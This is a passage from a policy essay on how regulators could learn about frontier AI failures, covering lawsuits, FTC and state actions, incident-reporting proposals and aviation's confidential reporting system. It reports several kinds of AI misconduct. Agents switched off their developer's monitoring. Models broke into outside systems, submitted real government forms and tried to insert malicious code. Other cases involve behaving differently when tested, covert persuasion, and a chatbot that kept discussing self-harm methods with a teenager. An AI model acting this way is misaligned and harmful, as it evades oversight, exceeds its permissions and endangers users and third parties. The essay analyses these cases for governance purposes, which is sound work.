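The FTC opened its own inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the agency planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives at the leading developers and at METR, the evaluator that had reviewed the incidents. By mid-October the agency had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

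In a consumer protection investigation, the FTC can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and can ask a federal court to enforce its demands. It can also order companies to file special reports for an industry-wide study, as it did in September 2025 when it questioned seven companies about chatbots that act as companions.

An inquiry into several companies could provide information that California's lawsuit cannot. If the FTC asked every developer how many tests it ran, what share of them had a live internet connection and how many break-ins occurred, it could calculate comparable rates. NHTSA similarly used its investigative powers to send one demand for crash reports to about 100 companies, though it failed to ask for mileage. But the law restricts what the FTC can publish from companies' confidential files, and so far the public has learned little from the inquiry except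 that it exists and which companies it targets.

Including METR gives the FTC evidence that the developers did not write themselves. But METR could examine Anthropic's files because Anthropic gave it access, and a company that expects an evaluator's notes to reach a regulator may share less next time.

In September, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable for any harm if their instructions to agents in a cybersecurity test result in a hack. Liability would give them a strong reason to disconnect their tests from the internet. But Anthropic found its own break-ins by voluntarily searching old records, and a company facing liability for whatever it finds might decide not to look. Regulators could reduce this risk by penalising concealment more heavily than the incident itself, as they did with Cruise.

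### A chatbot case with evidence

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Boone reports that the states allege ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, coached people to hurt themselves or others, and did particular harm to children. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

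Families had brought similar claims earlier. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August that year. His father had found the conversations on Adam's phone, so the parents had their main evidence before discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's records and question witnesses under oath.

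The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system, which scans messages for harmful content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, ChatGPT still kept the conversation going, discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. If so, OpenAI's software detected the danger, but no effective response followed.

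On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which it wrote that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. OpenAI said it had learned this over time, so it did not discover the failure through the lawsuit. But publicity around such cases probably led it to publish the explanation sooner, since it wrote that recent cases had persuaded it to share more.

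The company introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025. A month later it published test results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader judged 91% of the updated model's answers acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version, a drop of about three fifths in unacceptable answers. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

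| Question | Public answer | Time from the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What was the failure? | Safeguards weaken in long conversations | Same day |
| How often does it occur? | An estimate of users at risk, but not of harmful answers | 2 months |
| What causes it? | Safety training degrades, according to OpenAI | Same day |
| Does the remedy work? | Better scores on OpenAI's own test | 2 months |

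This was fast compared with the earlier histories; Tesla's regulators took years to reach the same stage. But OpenAI chose the test conversations and decided what counted as a good answer, and better test answers do not show that fewer users were harmed. There had also been an earlier public warning that another company's chatbot might have the same failure. In October 2024, six months before Adam Raine died, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

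The parents amended their complaint in October 2025 to argue that OpenAI had weakened its models' instructions on suicide in the year before their son's death. They compared successive versions of the guidelines OpenAI had published for its models. Disclosure therefore helped the lawsuit by giving the parents the documents they needed to make this argument.

OpenAI denied responsibility that November. It said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, he had bypassed its safeguards, and he had been at risk before he used the product. Both sides were quoting from the same conversations. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so the judge can read them but the public cannot. There was good reason for this, since the transcripts record a dead teenager's private thoughts, but it prevents other developers and researchers from checking whether the messages in the complaint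 were typical or finding when the safeguards began to fail.

A court could protect privacy and still help researchers, for instance by letting a few independent experts study sealed transcripts and publish what they learn about the software. Otherwise the details may never become public, particularly if the parties settle. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlements let the families avoid a painful trial, but they also meant that the public did not see the companies' records tested before a jury.

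The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's lawyers had asked for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial service. Such requests may discourage other families from suing, which would further distort the sample of cases. State attorneys general face less of this pressure. They can also ask for data about all of a chatbot's users, so the nine states' lawsuits are more likely to establish how often the failure occurs.

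### What OpenAI asked California to change

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, in August became the first major developer to ask California to change the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, when the Hugging Face break-in had happened, and to require stronger security throughout development. These changes would widen the reporting law and add an advance rule of conduct, since developers would have to monitor their models for potential serious incidents.

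But OpenAI defines those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in clearly qualifies, and because of the word "could", some failed attempts would too. A false murder tip to the police does not qualify, because it bypasses no security controls. The definition also seems to leave out an agent that defeats only its own developer's controls. That omission matters because in early October, according to Boone, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

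A narrow definition gives regulators fewer trivial reports and makes it easier for engineers to tell what they have to report. But OpenAI drafted this one just after a particular incident, and it fits that incident much better than it fits unfamiliar ones. A broader trigger, such as any action outside the limits the developer set for a test, would catch more early warnings but also produce many trivial reports.

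### California's November report

California's own proposals went much further. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and the Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. In preparing them, the agency consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

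The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. This would be the largest change, because SB 53 leaves each developer to set its own. The report also recommends requiring independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models. Both are advance rules, but a fixed standard could soon become obsolete, while independent testing would produce evidence even if the first standards were poorly chosen.

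The recommendation to expand incident reporting would widen an existing duty. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, had called for something similar eight days earlier. It argues that California needs enough information about serious incidents, a stronger system for evaluating models and a good method of deciding which reports deserve attention. The FAA overlooked the need for such a method with its monthly drone reports.

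Under another recommendation, developers would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Requiring the plans is an advance rule, while each shutdown order would be a case-by-case decision. California used a similar power when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits before outsiders knew the cause of the crash. Stopping a model could be harder, because a shutdown might itself cause damage if thousands of businesses depend on the model. Officials would therefore hesitate to order one on weak evidence. They would also have to learn of the danger in time to act.

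The state would also gain the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human help. This proposal has the least evidence from past incidents. Supporters can argue, as Kolt and colleagues do about spreading failures, that waiting for a bad case makes little sense if the first one might be irreversible. Critics can reply that nobody has tested where to put the limit. A cap on every developer would be an advance rule, while letting developers apply to exceed it would create permission cases. The state would learn more from permission cases, because applicants would have to explain what they were doing and how they controlled it.

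California has already passed two related laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, similar to the private certifiers Ball proposed. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on both. His other recommendations need new legislation, and he leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

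### The federal drafts and the White House pact

Congress could override much of this. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, resembles SB 53 in several ways. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks, including their thresholds for catastrophic risk and their incident response plans. These duties are fixed in advance and mainly require disclosure. The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

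The draft would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the restriction a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum that states now require into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little in return for overriding the states.

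The three-year limit would at least force Congress to reconsider. To count as planned adaptation, the law would also need a programme for gathering evidence before the deadline.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. It would impose a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

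A duty of care is a standard. The power to block a release resembles a permission case, except that a developer might not have to apply. If officials step in only when something worries them, they see evidence mainly about the models they already suspect, whereas requiring every developer to apply would give them evidence about every advanced model.

Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic agreed that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

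The Senate draft and Anthropic's differ in who has to go to court. Under the Senate draft, the government could act first, and the developer would have to bring evidence to reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's, the government would have to bring the evidence, although the developer holds most of it. An unexplained, worrying test result might justify a delay under the Senate draft, but would probably not prove an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's approach better protects companies from officials who block models for political reasons, and a judge would examine the government's evidence before a block took effect. It would work much better if the government also had a broad right to test models before release.

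The White House preferred voluntary measures. In early June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House on 29 September, one day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt the accord's framework in early October.

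The accord is not legally binding, so it is not an advance rule. Newsom compared leaving regulation to the companies to letting the fox guard the henhouse. But voluntary promises can gain legal force indirectly. If a company falsely advertises that it follows the accord, and someone finds out, the FTC could call the claim deceptive.

| Measure | Type | Latest step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Enforcement case | Filed 16 November 2026 |
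| FTC inquiry | Enforcement case | Subpoenas by 15 October |
| Florida and eight other states' chatbot lawsuits | Enforcement cases | Filed in June and October |
| OpenAI's request on SB 53 | Wider reporting duty and a rule on monitoring | Published in August |
| California's November report | Advance rules, a reporting duty and case-by-case shutdown orders | Recommendations, with legislation promised in 2027 |
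| Great American AI Act | Mainly disclosure duties | Discussion draft released in June |
| Senate draft | A standard and case-by-case blocking | Under negotiation in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Case-by-case blocking through a court | Published by Politico in October |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed 29 September |

### Do large companies want rules that hurt their rivals?

Some opponents of these rules suspect the motives of the companies that support them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture is when an industry, or its largest companies, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

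The economic argument is sound in principle. Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million regardless of company size. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, but 10% for one with revenue of $50 million. The large company might therefore welcome an audit rule even if regulators would learn nothing from it.

This objection applies less to SB 53 and the Great American AI Act, whose revenue thresholds spare most start-ups the heaviest duties. It applies more to California's November report, which calls for baseline standards for all AI companies. The state could scale those standards to how dangerous a model is, but it would then need a better measure of danger than computing power or revenue.

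Large companies also gain from weak rules. OpenAI's definition of a reportable incident would leave out many embarrassing failures, and Anthropic's draft would make it hard for the government to block a release. Legislators should therefore check more than a proposal's effect on rivals. They can also ask which of the sponsor's own recent failures the rule would have forced it to report. OpenAI's proposal would have required it to report the Hugging Face incident, but probably not the one in which agents switched off its monitoring.

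## Which frontier AI failures each mode can reveal

The victim of the Hugging Face break-in noticed it, while the agents that switched off OpenAI's monitoring left traces only inside the company. The table sorts frontier AI failures by how they become visible and shows what a regulator could learn about each from the available instruments. The last column covers advance rules other than reporting duties.

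| Failure | Enforcement case | Permission case | Reporting duty | Conduct rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to an identifiable user | That it happens, and often why | Only what testers think to look for | How often, if companies also count total use | Whether a remedy works, if someone compares outcomes |
| Action against outsiders | What victims notice and can trace | How well the developer contains its tests | Attacks that victims missed | Whether required barriers hold |
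| Behaviour visible only in the developer's records | Little, until something prompts a subpoena | A good deal, if officials can inspect the records | The most, if it covers testing and internal use | New evidence, if the rule requires monitoring |
| Small effects on many people | What the company intended | The size of the effect, if approval requires an experiment | Nothing, unless it covers experiments | Nothing without a comparison group |
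| Rare catastrophe | The cause, too late | Warning signs and weak precautions | Near misses | Little, though it may prevent harm |

### Harm that somebody can notice

Enforcement cases work best when victims know what caused the harm and have the evidence. Adam Raine's parents had both because the conversations were on his phone. Testers would have found the weakness before release only if they had thought to hold very long conversations with the model. But one family's lawsuit cannot establish how many other users received similar answers, so a regulator would have to order the company to count those users.

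Outsiders may receive evidence of a failure without recognising it. In one case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department had all 20 but could not tell from their being incomplete that an AI model had sent them.

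Developers can also be slow to tell the victims they know about. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. A duty to notify victims within days would help in such cases, because the developer already knows about the breach. But Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in California, New York or Illinois.

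In Europe, a report has already led to a case. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, although the attack arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

### Behaviour that only the developer can see

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how one developer handles worrying behaviour by its models. Monitoring software sends moderately serious alerts to safety and security teams, and employees report incidents on an internal chat platform. Executives can let staff use a new model temporarily before a full audit is complete. A regulator that required permission only for public release would therefore miss whatever the model did inside the company beforehand.

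If officials also required a permit for every version of a model used internally, they might soon be approving versions by template, as the FAA did with drone exemptions, because developers modify their internal models constantly. A reporting duty covering training, testing and internal use would be easier to run, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended one in September 2026. But a developer can report only what it finds, and Anthropic had records of break-ins for months before anyone searched them. GovAI therefore also wants governments to specify what data developers must keep.

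The definition of an incident matters especially here, because no victim will complain if the definition is too narrow. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "super intelligence control incident". As Hoefer explains, the term covers significant actions that nobody told an agent to take and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. It excludes cases where an attacker directed the model. Agents that switched off their developer's monitoring would seem to qualify.

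Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, often have no records to search. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents. The evidence would have to come from victims, security companies and researchers.

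### Small effects on many people

If a chatbot nudged millions of users towards one side of a political question, none of them could show that they would otherwise have kept their old opinion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment that measured such an effect by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

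Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, or 21 points. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found results consistent with that larger effect: across almost 19,000 conversations, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Kalla argues that such experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

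The eight-week experiment provides better evidence against a large covert effect than about the size of a small one. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 13,600 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, though researchers can use fewer if they know what participants thought beforehand. But a real shift of 1 percentage point would amount to 10,000 people in every million.

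A regulator could learn about such effects by requiring a randomised trial before approval, or by requiring companies to hand over the results of experiments they already run on their users. A duty to report incidents would not reveal these effects, because there is no incident to report. An enforcement case could uncover an instruction to persuade people covertly, but that would not show whether the persuasion worked. Meta's study of people who gave up Facebook measured an effect, but the public learned of it only through a lawsuit.

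### Rare catastrophes

Regulators cannot wait for a case when the first one might kill thousands of people. A clean record is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the models had stayed the same, three years without a catastrophe would rule out only an annual risk above 63%, at 95% confidence.

Kolt and colleagues, who favour early action against failures that spread, suggest that officials tighten standards once testers find a dangerous capability, before they finish measuring it. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how far the disease has travelled. The case for a strict measure can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. Critics object that such precautions give up a technology's benefits without properly weighing them. This objection is strongest for failures that would stay contained, since officials would still have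 time to respond after the first one.

Case-by-case decisions are well suited to finding missing precautions against a catastrophe because the developer must produce its evidence while officials can still refuse permission. Officials could ask, for example, whether anyone outside the company has tried to break the model's containment. The answer might reveal a gap, but it would not show how likely a catastrophe is.

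Near misses can provide evidence without a disaster. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that other safety-critical industries already report events that did no harm. In the nuclear industry, for example, any event that could have caused a fault in the backup heat-removal system is reportable, even if no fault occurred and the system wasn't needed at the time.

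However, counting near misses may not measure the danger. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) notes that even in aviation, nobody has shown that changes in the rate of lesser incidents predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. Individual near misses are more useful, because accidents usually require several things to go wrong in sequence and a near miss can reveal what interrupted the sequence. For instance, when Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, its maintainer refused the code.

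### How many clean tests are enough

Permission cases and conduct rules often depend on tests before release, and ruling out a rare failure takes many tests. By the 3/*n* limit used earlier for drone flights, testers need about 60,000 trials without a failure to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 at 95% confidence. If one trial fails, they need about 95,000 in total.

The break-ins that Anthropic found in its first search were so rare that a test of 10,000 similar runs would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including any.

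At a hypothetical $20 per trial, 60,000 trials would cost $1.2 million, which a leading developer can afford. Ruling out a failure that occurs once in a million tasks would take three million trials and $60 million. The developer would need to repeat the trials for the next version unless it could show that the changes didn't affect the results.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and this sometimes affects their behaviour, according to Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos 5.2, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

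### Keeping up with new models

Mythos 5, which caused most of the trouble in AISI's July test, had two successors by 12 November, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. The table assumes roughly that pace, one new version every two months, for some of the cases and rules in the earlier histories.

| Process | Time taken | New versions in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic finds its break-ins, then revises its explanation | 7 weeks | About 1 |
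| California sues OpenAI after the Hugging Face announcement | Just under 4 months | About 2 |
| FTC writes the children's privacy rule that Congress ordered | 12 months | 6 |
| FAA turns its night-flight proposal into a final rule | 23 months | 11 or 12 |
| NHTSA investigates Autopilot until Tesla's recall | 28 months | 14 |
| FTC's complaint against Wyndham leads to an appeals ruling | 38 months | 19 |

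A case can move much faster than a rulemaking when the regulator already has the power to act. California suspended Cruise's permits within 22 days. But a case can take longer than most rulemakings if the company fights it in court.

How much the delay matters depends on what the regulator learns. A failure rate may apply to only one version of a model, as Anthropic found when it ran newer models through the simulated Mythos 5 incident. An explanation of why a model failed can stay useful for longer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper reported similar results for other companies' models. Developers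 can therefore still use this finding after Mythos 5 is retired, for example to design monitors that read a model's reasoning.

Findings about people and equipment probably stay valid longest. If someone leaves a test connected to the internet, any sufficiently capable model might escape, and if a warning doesn't reach the security team, it hardly matters which model triggered it. Slow procedures such as rulemaking are therefore better suited to logging, containment and notification than to the behavior of a particular model.

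### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation has long experience of getting people to report failures that could embarrass them. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

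The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, then asked NASA to run it, because NASA does not punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, if a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate, though it can still find the pilot in violation. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. It also does not cover anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

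NASA removes identifying details from each report, returns the part with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. The FAA may not ask NASA for information that might reveal who was involved.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. It has received over 2.3 million in total. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that can fix a problem, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert in 2023, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, and arranged to correct them. NASA also says the reports contributed to larger changes, including a 1981 rule against distracting airline crews at critical moments. The small corrections are better evidence of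 the reports' effect, because the responsible organisation confirmed each problem and described what it would do.

The reports cannot show how often anything goes wrong. People choose whether to file them, so they are not a random sample, as the National Research Council explains. The annual total fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic kept many aircraft on the ground, but the drop does not measure the risk of each flight. The waiver also gives a pilot who has broken a rule more reason to report than one whose instruments failed. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

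NASA surveyed pilots to estimate the rates of safety problems. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that a review advised against using the survey's data to measure rates or trends. Some airlines get better counts from flight recorders, which capture every flight by a properly equipped aircraft but not what the pilot intended. AI developers' logs could similarly be used to count failures, and staff reports could help explain them.

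### Copying it for AI

Bommasani and colleagues cited ASRS in 2025 as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting. Later proposals borrow different parts of the aviation system. GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends learning from an EU aviation regulation that combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, protects people from punishment, and removes names from reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports the researcher Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to separate reports from liability and have an independent body investigate, as the NTSB does for American air accidents.

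In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) focus more on outside researchers. Many don't report flaws because they lack legal protection, or they tell only one developer about a flaw that several developers' systems share. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report and a centre that would pass it to every affected company. The airlines had no such system in 1974.

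One objection is that protection weakens accountability. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report what a company knew and when. An injured person would need that information to prove negligence. A company with a broad safe harbour could run careless tests, report each break-in promptly and never be held liable for any of them.

A narrower version could avoid much of this. Like the FAA's waiver, it could exclude deliberate misconduct and incidents that injure someone. It could also limit only the regulator's penalties, so victims could still sue and demand the company's logs. The five-year condition would be harder to copy, because most pilots can expect to go five years without a violation, while OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A regulator could instead waive the penalty the first time a failure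 mode occurs, then withdraw the protection if the company let the same failure recur without trying to fix it.

Anonymity would also protect companies less than it protects pilots, because there are so few frontier developers. California faces the same difficulty with its incident summaries. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends grouping reports into broad categories that each contain several, which would hide the developer better, but its competitors would learn less.

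Individual employees risk their jobs by reporting and gain nothing from a waiver of their employer's fines, so confidentiality could do more for them. With a confidential channel to an outside body, anyone on the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May could have reported it.
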